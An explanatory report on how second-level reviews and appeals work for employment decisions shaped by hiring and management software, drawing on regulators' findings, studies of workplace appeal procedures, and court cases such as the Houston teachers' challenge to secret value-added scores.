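# Second-Level Review of AI-Supported Employment Decisions

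## What is a second-level review of an AI-supported employment decision?

In a second-level review, someone who did not make a decision re-examines it and has the power to change it. Employers have long held such reviews, mostly as appeals against discipline or dismissal, and software now contributes to many of the decisions under review. An employment decision is AI-supported when a software output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, influenced the result, whoever formally made the decision. The affected person may be a job applicant, an employee or a platform worker. Platform workers are drivers or couriers who get work through an app and can lose it through deactivation, when the platform suspends or closes their account.

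Suppose an online test gives an applicant a low score and a recruiter rejects her. She replies that the test froze halfway through. A second recruiter opens the file, finds that the test malfunctioned, and moves her on to an interview. This is a second-level review, and it ends in a reversal, meaning that a new decision replaces the first-level one. If the second recruiter had only confirmed that her score was below the pass mark, she would still have had a review, but a much poorer one.

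### Where software enters

Employers mostly use software early in hiring, before an applicant has met anyone. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, their tools scored and ranked CVs, and also scored play in online games, written answers and interview transcripts. Some tools evaluated the language and tone of an applicant's speech on video to predict personality. One company in the findings had about 10,000 applications for 100 trainee places, which shows why such tools appeal to employers. The employers took part voluntarily, so the evidence is more useful for showing which tools exist than how common they are.

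Employers also use software to manage people after hiring them, which researchers call algorithmic management. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include plain scheduling software as well as AI. Only 14% of firms across the six countries had tools for sanctioning poor performance. Among managers who used any of the tools, the most common worry, shared by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

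Software can also supply the evidence of misconduct. National Law Review's *Working From Home or Hardly Working?* recounts a 2026 Australian case, *Kumar v Hansen Corporation*. A manager noticed that a database manager kept joining online meetings late, and checked his login and security records. They showed almost no activity on days he had claimed as full working days. He largely admitted it, the company dismissed him, and the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, upheld the dismissal. This is a mild example of software's role in such decisions, because a manager became suspicious before checking the records and the employee could answer the allegations before anyone decided.

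Selecting people for layoffs is more contentious. In July 2026, 26 employees sued Meta over its plan to cut about 8,000 jobs (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). They allege that the company drew on activity monitoring, dashboards of how much each person used AI, and algorithmically assisted performance rankings, measures that all drop when someone is on medical or parental leave. Meta replied that people made the decisions, not AI. A Meta director declared that business leaders had applied neutral criteria, including past performance ratings (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The judge refused to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions going to the merits". The two accounts are closer than they sound, because if software helped to produce the ratings and leaders then chose by them,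 people made the decisions with AI support.

### From a score to a rejection

A score usually leads to an adverse decision, one that goes against the person, through a cut-off. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. Each applicant played 12 or 16 online games. For each client, pymetrics had trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gave the applicant's play a score between 0 and 1. The output was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it.

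A cut-off hides how close a case was, which is among the first things a reviewer would want to know. A score of 0.49 gets the same label as 0.05, even though it is much closer to 0.51, which gets the opposite label. Some clients preferred three or five bands, which helps a little. On average, a position drew 2,404 applications and 41.8% of applications got no recommendation, so roughly a thousand people per position fell below the cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as rejection, reasoning that nobody can read that many files. I think this is a fair assumption, but they could not check it because they saw only the recommendations and not the employers' final choices.

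The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before a human recruiter sees their application. In a pending US lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, sometimes within minutes or in the middle of the night. Workday estimated that its tools had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, according to Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List*.

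### Four safeguards that people confuse

Employers, lawyers and software vendors all speak of "human oversight" or "the right to appeal" when they may mean quite different things.

| Safeguard | Who acts, and when | What it can put right | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human check | The recruiter or manager, before the decision takes effect | An error, before it does harm | The checker's own mistakes |
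| Second-level review | Someone else in the organisation, usually afterwards | One person's result, fairly quickly | The software itself |
| External review | A tribunal, court, ombudsman or regulator, afterwards | An unlawful decision, even if the employer objects | Lost time, and often a decision that was wrong but reasonable |
| Audit | An auditor, across many decisions | A pattern invisible in any single file | Anyone's individual rejection |

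The human check is part of the first-level decision. The ICO counts it only if the person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Many checks don't meet this standard. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submitted them.

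A single check may not be enough, partly because reviewers focus on the candidates who are already ahead. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when the available evidence contradicts it. The check also usually happens before the affected person has said anything. A manager looking at a low activity score may not know that the employee was on leave for half the period, which the employee could point out immediately.

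The next two rows of the table use the standard distinction between internal review, where the body that made a decision re-examines it, and external review, where a separate body does. The distinction comes from *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), which analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its draft AI ethics principles and sorted the appeals that people proposed into these two types. A second-level review inside an employer is internal. Several submitters thought internal review was the practical option, since the organisation that runs a system is usually best placed to reverse its results.

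It is also the option most exposed to shared assumptions. *Chand v EE Limited*, a British case that did not involve AI, illustrates the risk. The phone company EE dismissed a customer adviser of 16 years' service over four transactions in 2022 that it called fraud. A second manager heard her internal appeal and reached the same conclusion. An employment tribunal later found no reasonable basis for calling any of the four fraud, so the second manager had repeated the first one's mistake. The tribunal still upheld the dismissal, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled it unfair in 2026, as Solicitors Journal's *Chand v EE Limited* reports.

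Outside reviewers are independent, but they often answer a narrower question than the affected person would like. VWV's *Unfair Or Wrongful Dismissal?* (2026), a law firm's note on a British benefits official who had opened her son's records without permission, distinguishes two types of claim. In an unfair dismissal claim, the tribunal decides whether the employer acted reasonably and must not substitute its own view. In a wrongful dismissal claim, which rests on the contract, the tribunal decides for itself whether the conduct justified dismissal without notice. In the official's unfair dismissal claim, the first tribunal substituted its own view and ordered her reinstatement. The appeal tribunal allowed the employer's appeal in 2026, more than six years after she opened the records in December 2019.

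Winning an appeal also does not fix the system that made the decision. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which for four years matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically raised debts. A tribunal overturned debts for people who appealed, but the scheme continued. The government conceded that the whole scheme was unlawful only after a class action, and many people who received debt notices never contested them. A similar problem could arise with pymetrics, which kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other positions. If one employer reversed its decision on appeal, the same results would still be used at the next.

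Audits examine the system as a whole, and what they find depends on how the results are grouped. American regulators compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. Across all pymetrics applications, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, about one in ten failed the standard for Black applicants. A rejected applicant could not have detected this pattern from a single rejection letter, but finding it does not get any applicant an interview.

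Job seekers seem to grasp the difference. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 Americans choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. Offering human re-review after a rejection raised the chance that they picked a system by about 16 percentage points, an independent bias audit raised it by about 7, and having a human make the initial decision raised it by about 27. The effect of re-review held whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, which suggests that people want re-review partly for its own sake. However, the choices were hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort.

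An audit can, however, identify decisions to review. The tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests whether proxies for a protected characteristic, such as race, lowered an applicant's score. It can check all the decisions from a given period and give the auditor a ranked list of suspect ones, or check each decision as it is made and send suspect rejections to a human before they become final.

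### The choices that define a review

Employers that promise a "human review" can offer very different things, depending largely on whether it happens only on request or automatically for every decision of a given kind. Review on request is cheaper, but it puts the burden on the affected person, who has to know that there was a decision, suspect that it was wrong and have the time to pursue it. Lyons and colleagues emphasize that people differ in knowledge and resources, and that those with the least of either are the least likely to appeal. Automatic review reaches them too, but it is hard to do properly when a thousand applicants fall below the cutoff for a single position. An employer might therefore keep it for high-impact decisions, those that materially affect someone's job, pay or chance of being hired, or for cases that an audit tool has flagged.

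Within an organisation, a reviewer may be asked whether the first decision was reasonable or whether it was right, the same distinction as between the two dismissal claims. The reviewer can either check that the manager followed the procedure and had grounds, or make a fresh assessment (*de novo*, in legal terms), deciding again from the underlying evidence and giving the first result no weight. Software widens the gap between these two kinds of review. A rejection for scoring 0.48 against a cut-off of 0.5 easily passes the first kind because it follows the rule, and only a fresh assessment would examine whether the applicant could do the job. Even a fresh assessment leaves questions open, as Lyons and colleagues point out, such as whether the reviewer should test how the algorithm worked and whether the reviewer may rely on the same information it used.

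A review may also be binding, so that its outcome replaces the first decision, or advisory, so that it produces only a recommendation. An advisory review meets the definition above only if the recommendation goes to someone other than the manager who made the first decision. Otherwise, the same person decides both times.

Most of the 65 submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied treated contesting an algorithmic decision much like contesting a human one, through the same complaints processes, ombudsmen and courts, with a human reviewer at the end. Few submitters asked whether procedures built to catch human error would also catch software errors. Lyons and colleagues suspect that submitters favoured the existing procedures because they were familiar, but accept that these procedures may be the best available. The submissions date from 2019 and came mainly from universities and companies,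 so they don't show what the public thinks. The ICO found that many employers also had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions, which it called a good basis to build on. Many had not added the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions, because they did not think they were making such decisions.

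## How do existing appeals in human resources work, and how well?

Employers designed their internal appeals for existing employees. An employee can often contest a warning or a dismissal, but a rejected job applicant usually has no internal appeal. Many of the employers that volunteered evidence to the ICO let applicants contest a rejection, but these employers may be more careful than most. Elsewhere, applicants can ask for feedback, but recruiters can ignore them. Almost everything researchers know about how well appeals work therefore comes from discipline and dismissal cases.

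### The British disciplinary appeal

Acas' *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) sets the minimum standard in Great Britain. Acas is a public body that advises employers and workers and helps them settle disputes. The Code covers misconduct, poor performance and grievances, which are complaints that employees raise. It does not cover redundancy, so an employee whom a ranking tool selects for redundancy cannot rely on it for an appeal. It also applies mainly to people legally classed as employees, which leaves out job applicants and many platform workers (Acas, 2015).

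Under the Code, an employer investigates before it accuses anyone. In misconduct cases, different people should run the investigation and the hearing if the employer has enough managers. The employer then writes to the employee with enough detail for her to prepare an answer, normally enclosing copies of the written evidence. At the hearing she can respond, present her own evidence and call witnesses. The employer gives its decision in writing, and if it dismisses her it must give reasons and tell her she can appeal.

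To appeal, the employee sets out her grounds in writing. A manager with no previous involvement should hear the case "wherever possible", a qualification that matters a lot in a small firm. She may bring a colleague or a union representative, who can present her case and confer with her but cannot answer questions for her. If that person is unavailable, the employer must accept a reasonable new time within five working days of the original one. Grievances follow a similar route: a written complaint to a manager who is not its subject, a meeting, a written decision and then an appeal.

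The Code sets no deadline for hearing an appeal beyond "without unreasonable delay". It does not specify whether the appeal manager should make a fresh assessment or only check that the first decision was reasonable. It also does not list remedies, although an appeal manager can normally cancel a dismissal or replace it with a warning.

An employer does not break the law just by ignoring the Code, but an employment tribunal must take the failure into account. When an employee wins her claim, the tribunal can raise her award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the Code, or cut it by up to 25% if she did. This gives employers much more reason to hold an appeal than to make sure it is a good one.

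Acas is revising its disciplinary and grievance Code. Acas (2026) consulted from July to September on a draft that keeps the basic steps but puts more emphasis on settling problems informally, including through mediation. It also asked whether using AI in disciplinary and grievance processes raises issues that Acas should address. In *Consulting on updates to the Acas disciplinary and grievance Code*, Taylor expects the new version to take effect in 2027.

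### American appeals without a union

Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that is not specifically unlawful, so non-union employers decide whether to offer an appeal. *Adoption and Use of Dispute Resolution Procedures in the Nonunion Workplace* (Colvin, 2004) cites 1990s research showing that as many as half of non-union workplaces had no formal complaints procedure. Existing procedures vary widely in who decides, which complaints are accepted and whether the employee can bring someone along.

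The simplest form of appeal is the open-door policy, which invites employees to take a complaint to a manager, often one above their own supervisor. It usually has no rules of evidence, deadline or stated standard for deciding the complaint. The manager listens, asks around and responds using the authority they already have.

A multi-step appeal adds some structure. Colvin studied TRW, an American manufacturer of car parts and satellites, which he chose as a likely best case. In one of its divisions, an employee first gave her supervisor a written statement of the dispute. If that did not resolve it, a more senior manager who had not been involved reviewed the complaint, while the local human resources manager tried to mediate. Up to this point, every decision-maker was part of management. Employees who were still dissatisfied could go to a committee of colleagues or an outside mediator,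 and finally to an arbitrator.

**Peer review** puts the employee's colleagues on the appeal panel. TRW's airbag and seat-belt division introduced it in 1992, partly to make a union less attractive to its workers. Employees could use it only to appeal a final warning or a dismissal, and not when the company had eliminated their job. They had three working days to file a request, and the company had to convene a panel within 45 days.

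To form the panel, the employee drew four managers' names at random, kept two, made one an alternate and discarded the last. She then drew five names from workers in her occupational group and kept three, so her peers outnumbered the managers. Nobody from human resources or her chain of command could serve, nor could anyone with a recent disciplinary record.

After a day's training, the panel heard the employee and then the supervisor, neither of whom could bring a representative. It could question witnesses, call more witnesses and examine company files. A senior human resources manager who had taken no part in the original decision gathered the documents and advised on policy, which gave the company some influence over what the panellists saw. The panellists could decide only whether managers had applied company policy correctly, not whether the policy was good, although they were also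 trained to use common sense.

Panellists voted by secret ballot, and the chair stopped opening ballots once one side had a majority, so that nobody could tell who had dissented. If the employee won, the company removed the warning or reinstated her with back pay and benefits, which are strong remedies for an internal appeal.

Peer review suited production workers better than it did professionals. When another TRW division offered its white-collar staff a choice between a panel of colleagues and an outside mediator, so few chose the panel that the division dropped it. Many of their colleagues were managers or hoped to be, and staff thought an outsider would be more independent.

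An **ombuds office** hears concerns in confidence, explains the available options and may raise a problem with management, but it normally cannot overturn a decision. It can therefore help someone obtain a second-level review but does not provide one. The idea is older than the name. *Arbitration of Job Security* describes a non-union company that appointed "Employee Relations Representatives" in 1946 to help employees pursue grievances. The company's grievance procedure ran through higher levels of management and ended in arbitration.

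In **employer-sponsored arbitration**, an outside arbitrator hears an employee's legal claims instead of a court. The practice spread after the Supreme Court ruled in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991) that an arbitration agreement could cover claims under employment statutes. Employers liked it because they expected it to be faster than litigation and less likely to produce the very large awards juries sometimes make. The arbitrator decides whether the employer broke the law, so an employee who was treated unfairly but lawfully will lose.

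TRW's version, from 1995, was unusually generous. The employee could bring a lawyer, obtain relevant documents and question one witness under oath before the hearing. The arbitrator could order anything a court could, and had to give written reasons. The decision bound the company but not the employee, who could still sue. TRW's lawyers had wanted employees to sign binding agreements, but its human resources managers objected that this would look hostile, and the managers won after nine months of debate.

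Employees at TRW took 72 disputes to mediation or arbitration from 1995 to 1997, but only three reached an arbitrator, because the procedure required mediation first and most cases ended there. The largest group, 27 cases, concerned layoffs of employees in legally protected groups. Four concerned demotions or refused promotions, which shows that someone turned down for a job may be able to appeal if she already works for the employer. Some employees got their jobs back or moved to new ones in the company as part of a settlement. About half the employees came to mediation without a lawyer, and Colvin worries that some settled legal claims without advice.

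### Union grievances and just cause

Nearly all unionised workplaces in the United States have a grievance procedure that ends in binding arbitration (Colvin, 2013, *Participation Versus Procedures in Non-Union Dispute Resolution*). The procedure is part of the union's contract with the employer and covers every worker the union represents. Unions represent a small minority of American workers.

An employee usually starts by raising the problem with her supervisor, with help from a union steward. If they cannot settle it, the union files a written grievance and takes it to successively higher managers. The contract sets a deadline for each step, often a few days. If management still refuses, the union decides whether to go to arbitration. This is an important limit, because a union may decline to pay for a weak case even when the employee badly wants to continue.

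The union and the employer choose the arbitrator together and usually split the fee. At the hearing, both sides present documents and question each other's witnesses. In a discipline case, the employer must normally prove it had "just cause". Arbitrators vary somewhat in how they apply this standard, but they typically ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the employer investigated fairly before deciding, whether the evidence proves the misconduct, whether the employer treated other employees the same way, and whether the penalty fits the offence.

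An arbitrator who finds no just cause for dismissal can reinstate the employee with full back pay. If the arbitrator finds that the employee did something wrong but did not deserve dismissal, the arbitrator can usually substitute a suspension or reinstate her without back pay. Arbitrators therefore have more freedom than British tribunals have in unfair dismissal claims, or than TRW's peer panels had. Among established procedures, just-cause arbitration comes closest to a fresh assessment by someone independent of the employer.

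### Amazon's appeal panels

Amazon is a rare documented example of a large company that set up an appeal process and then narrowed it. In 2017 it introduced Pivot, a programme for office staff whose managers considered them underperformers. BenefitsPRO's *Amazon workers can avoid firing by appealing to a jury of peers* (2018) describes the experience of a Seattle employee it calls Jane. She could leave with severance pay, spend several weeks trying to meet a performance plan, or appeal to a panel of co-workers by videoconference.

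Jane could choose either one manager or three non-managers as her panel. She received a list of candidates in advance, and employees could strike out some they expected to be unsympathetic. She had a few thousand words to answer her manager's criticisms. The company appointed a "career ambassador" to guide her, who suggested removing details that Jane thought the panel needed. She could not watch her manager's presentation, and the manager spoke last. After she lost, she had one business day to choose between about a month's severance pay and the performance plan.

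About 30% of appellants won, according to people familiar with the programme. Amazon declined to release figures, so the number of appeals is unknown. Winners could keep their jobs or look for new ones in the company under a different manager. The strongest complaint was about limits on what the panel could consider. A lawyer said a client who had recently moved from the job Amazon hired her for to a different one had to confine her appeal to the performance problems her manager had listed. If a panel cannot consider why someone performed badly, it can do little more than check the manager's list.

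In April 2019, according to The Daily Beast's *How Amazon Stacks the Deck Against Workers Fighting to Keep Their Jobs*, Amazon abolished the initial appeal, so employees could appeal only after trying the performance plan and failing it. Amazon called the changes improvements and said that a second manager now had to approve each entry into Pivot. A 2019 company form that The Seattle Times obtained shows that severance pay fell if the employee tried the plan and failed, and fell again if she then appealed and lost. Even an employee with a fair chance of winning might sensibly take the larger severance at the start.

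Amazon's warehouse workers have a separate appeal, which the company says covers most types of termination. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon reinstated Jennifer Bates, a union organiser in Alabama, with back pay after a dispute about her leave. Amazon said she had not answered its requests for information but conceded that it could have made them clearer. The appeal can evidently reverse a dismissal, but her case had attracted international attention, and most dismissed warehouse workers would not have such support.

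### How often employees appeal, and how often they win

Formal procedures handle only a small share of workplace conflict. For Acas' *How prevalent is individual conflict at work in Great Britain in 2025?*, the National Centre for Social Research surveyed 4,558 working-age people, 44% of whom had experienced conflict at work in the previous year. Of those, 45% discussed it with their manager, 19% did nothing, 9% made a formal grievance or complaint, and fewer than 0.5% filed a tribunal claim. The survey covered quarrels with colleagues and customers as well as disputes with managers, so the 9% is not the share of management decisions that employees contest. Even so, 31% said their conflict was mainly or completely unresolved, far more than the 9% who complained formally.

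American figures for discipline are more relevant, though older. Colvin's 2013 article uses a 2003 telephone survey of senior managers at 261 non-union telecommunications workplaces. On average, these workplaces disciplined 14% of their core workers in a year and dismissed nearly 7%. Employees appealed about 7% of disciplinary decisions. This came to roughly one disciplinary grievance a year for every 230 employees.

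Employees who do appeal usually lose. Colvin analysed a larger set of cases in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, which covers all the employer-sponsored employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed over five years.

| Procedure | Period | Employees who won |
|---|---|---|
| TRW's peer review panels | 1992–97 | 10 of 160 (6%) |
| Disciplinary appeals in 261 non-union telecoms workplaces | 2003 | 4.7% on average, including partial wins |
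| Amazon's panels for office staff | 2017–18 | About 30% |
| Employer-sponsored arbitration | 2003–07 | 21.4% |

These rates are not directly comparable. The telecoms figure is an average across workplaces, and it may be too low if workplaces with no appeals were counted as zero. The arbitration cases are a select group, because only 1,213 of the 3,945 ended in an award after a hearing. Colvin notes that employees won less often in arbitration than published studies found they did in court, but that may be because the cases that reach court are stronger.

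A low success rate also has several possible explanations. Managers may have decided most cases correctly, reviewers may have sided with managers too readily, or the rules may have given reviewers few grounds for overturning decisions. The rules clearly mattered at TRW, where employees who won often did so because a manager had got the form or timing of a warning wrong, not because the panel disagreed about their conduct. Human resources managers were surprised at how strictly panellists held supervisors to the rules. Colvin suggests that panellists looked for breaches of policy because they could overturn a decision only on that ground. None of these studies had an independent judgement of which decisions were wrong, so none can show how many errors the reviewers missed.

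In *Dispute Resolution in the Nonunion Firm*, Lewin (1987) analysed appeals at three large American companies from 1980 to 1983. Employees whose appeals ended at higher levels were more likely to have won, but few appeals got that far. Senior reviewers may be less inclined to protect a supervisor they hardly know. People with weak cases may also give up early, which would raise the success rate at higher levels even if senior reviewers were no more generous.

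Appeals might still help by making managers more careful. TRW's managers told Colvin that the prospect of facing a peer panel did this for them, but his later survey offers little support. Workplaces with more independent decision-makers and more levels of appeal had more grievances and appeals, but not significantly fewer disciplinary actions or dismissals. Workplaces that involved employees more in everyday decisions had fewer disciplinary actions, dismissals and appeals. The survey covers many more workplaces than the interviews, but it shows only associations within one industry.

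More recent evidence from the United States Postal Service is also discouraging. Narayan (2024), in *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, studied the agency's move from telephone to online discrimination complaints. Complaints of sex discrimination rose sharply in areas with better broadband, where the new system was easier to use, but the gaps between men and women in hiring, promotion and turnover did not change correspondingly. A 10% increase in complaints changed women's share of hires or departures by less than 1%. The study measured changes across the workforce, not the outcome of each complaint, so individual complainants may still have benefited.

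### What happens to people who appeal

Employees often fear that an appeal will count against them, and older research partly supports this fear. Lewin matched employees who had appealed with similar employees who had not, and followed both groups after the appeals ended. The appellants received lower performance ratings and fewer promotions, and more of them left. Lewin and Peterson (1999), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Grievance Activity*, studied the same question in four unionised organisations, tracking ratings, attendance and promotions after grievances.

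Brian Klaas and Angelo DeNisi found in a 1989 study that supervisors gave lower performance ratings to employees who had filed grievances against them. In *Voicing discontent* (1992), Olson interpreted the research up to then as suggesting that managers punish people who file grievances, both in their ratings and in their chances of promotion.

Appellants might have done worse even without retaliation, because they are often already on bad terms with their manager and some are performing badly. Matching on age, occupation or experience does not control for either factor. Lewin also found that the supervisors of appellants had lower ratings, fewer promotions and higher turnover than comparable supervisors. Retaliation by supervisors would not explain this. Senior managers may have penalised both sides for the dispute, or appeals may be more common in badly run teams.

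*Experiencing mistreatment at work* (Boswell and Olson-Buchanan, 2004) compared employees who felt mistreated and filed a grievance with those who felt mistreated but did not file, to separate the effect of filing from the effect of having a complaint. Filing made no additional difference to whether employees withdrew from their work, for example by preparing to leave, according to a summary in Business Psychology - Latest Findings. This is a fairer comparison than the earlier ones, and it weakens the case that appealing is harmful in itself. But the study did not cover how managers rated employees, so it does not rule out the kind of retaliation that Klaas and DeNisi described.

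Even a successful appeal can leave the employee in a difficult position. A Seattle lawyer told BenefitsPRO that four of his clients had appealed under Amazon's Pivot programme and one had won. That client soon left for another company because he still worked for the manager who had tried to remove him. Amazon later began assigning advisers who could help employees move to another team after winning an appeal.

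## Where do ordinary appeals fall short when software shaped the decision?

An ordinary appeal is designed for a decision made by a manager who can explain it and answer questions about it. When software shaped the decision, the manager may know little more about it than the person appealing.

| | An employee's ordinary appeal | What an AI-supported decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Open to employees, mainly over discipline, dismissal and grievances | A route for applicants and platform workers too |
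| Knowing about the software | Rarely matters, because the employee knows a manager decided | Notice that software influenced the result |
| Reasons | The allegation, in enough detail to answer it | The score, the cut-off and the information that lowered the score |
| Evidence | Copies of documents and witness statements | The input data, and a way to check or repeat the calculation |
| Questioning the decision-maker | Often possible at a hearing | Someone who can test the software with different inputs |
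| Remedy | Cancel or reduce the penalty | The same, plus correct the fault and find the other people it affected |
| Number of cases | About one a year for every 230 employees in Colvin's telecoms survey | Possibly hundreds a year from applicants alone |

### Getting as far as an appeal

Acas has proposed replacing "employee" with "worker", a wider legal category, in most of its new Code, but neither term covers job applicants. The change would also have little legal force, since tribunals could still adjust awards only for employees.

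Applicants may not know there is anything to contest. Lawsuits over hiring software remain rare, and experts cited in Boursorama's French news report *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think this may be because many applicants do not know that employers use it. Chang (2026) writes in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley's rejections frequently came before anyone at the employer had opened his file. A reviewer of such a rejection has no original decision-maker to question.

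Reasons help only if the affected person can use them. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows why she lost, but she cannot check the score, compare it with other people's or find out what would have changed it. In *When AI screens women out, an appeal pathway must be available*, Tsipursky suggests giving a category of reason instead, such as an unexplained employment gap. This would be more useful to a woman whose six-month gap was parental leave, because she has the evidence to explain it.

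### The Houston teachers

Houston's public school teachers had better appeal rights than most employees, but they still could not challenge the scores that threatened their jobs. Starting in 2011, the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. This account of the system comes from the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas.

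The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. SAS's result, divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), placed the teacher in one of five bands, with anything below −2 in the lowest. The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 led to different ratings even though they are not meaningfully different. From 2012 to 2014, student performance counted for half of a teacher's overall appraisal.

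In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal. It removed only 20% to 25% of those teachers each year. Even so, dozens of teachers took severance packages after the district proposed to end their contracts. The union's president identified 12 members who had lost their contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without a termination hearing.

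Those hearings would have been generous by ordinary standards. Under Texas law, a teacher could bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine every adverse witness, present her own evidence and address the school board before its final decision. However, nobody at the hearing could have checked her score. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district neither calculated nor audited the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than any teacher would have had. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

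Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking property without due process of law, and a public employee whose contract promises continued employment has a property interest in the job. The judge therefore had to decide how much process the teachers were due, which depends partly on the risk of a mistake and on how much extra safeguards would reduce it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had already held that a school must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error.

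The closest precedent is *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. They could cross-examine the laboratory's director, but the samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The Fifth Circuit overturned the dismissals. A witness can explain how a test generally works without knowing whether something went wrong with one sample, and the Houston judge thought the teachers were in the same position. The teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because experts broadly accept drug tests but disagree about whether models like EVAAS measure good teaching.

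The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said that protecting those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights, and that the proper remedy was to stop basing employment decisions on secret scores. The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. The judge found this impossible to believe because the district had set targets for removing low-scoring teachers.

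In May 2017 the judge allowed the procedural claim to proceed to trial and dismissed the rest, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. A government needs only a conceivable reason for its choice to defeat that kind of claim, and even a crude measure can meet that standard. The surviving claim therefore concerned whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly, not whether they measured effective teaching.

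The parties settled that October without a trial. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, adds that the ban lasts as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

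The reasoning applies to few other workers. Hilligoss explains in *Litigation can help curb algorithmic discrimination in hiring* that due process claims work only against public employers, and only for people with a property interest in their job. Neither an applicant for a teaching post in Houston nor a teacher at a private school would have had a due process claim.

### What evidence would be enough?

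The court established that a general description of the method is not enough, but it did not need to decide what would be. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning an individual decision: evidence that the software used wrong information about the person, that it missed information that would have changed the result, or that other equally well-supported models would have reached a different result. An ordinary appeal manager could judge the first two if the employee could see what information the software used. The third requires someone who can build or run other models.

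Stewart studied 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms in employment, credit, housing and other fields to see how much access to evidence matters. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Once people had access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of access. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also did all the coding alone. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the software, but people who can do that already have a better case.

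No one can question software at a hearing, but people can test it. Stewart proposes giving an affected person the right to submit altered versions of her own details and see whether the score changes. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

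An applicant to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, did something similar without any such right. The company rejected her immediately when she gave her real date of birth. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth and got an interview, according to HR Dive.

### One appeal, many errors

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law, alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women 55 or over and men 60 or over. More than 200 applicants were affected. The company denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle in 2023. If a rejected applicant had appealed, a sympathetic reviewer might have given her an interview and left the age setting in place for everyone else. Stewart notes that the Commission had to examine results across applicants to establish the scale of the problem.

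Unequal rejection rates are much harder to detect than an age limit, which is easy to expose because changing one date reverses the result. Bommasani and colleagues found that Black applicants had sent about 40,000 applications to the pymetrics positions that failed the regulators' 0.8 standard for their group. If those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more of the applications would have passed, but the calculation doesn't show which ones. A reviewer who opens one of the rejected files sees a low score and a correctly applied rule. Even if she reassesses the applicant and reverses the rejection, she still doesn't learn whether rejection rates differ between groups.

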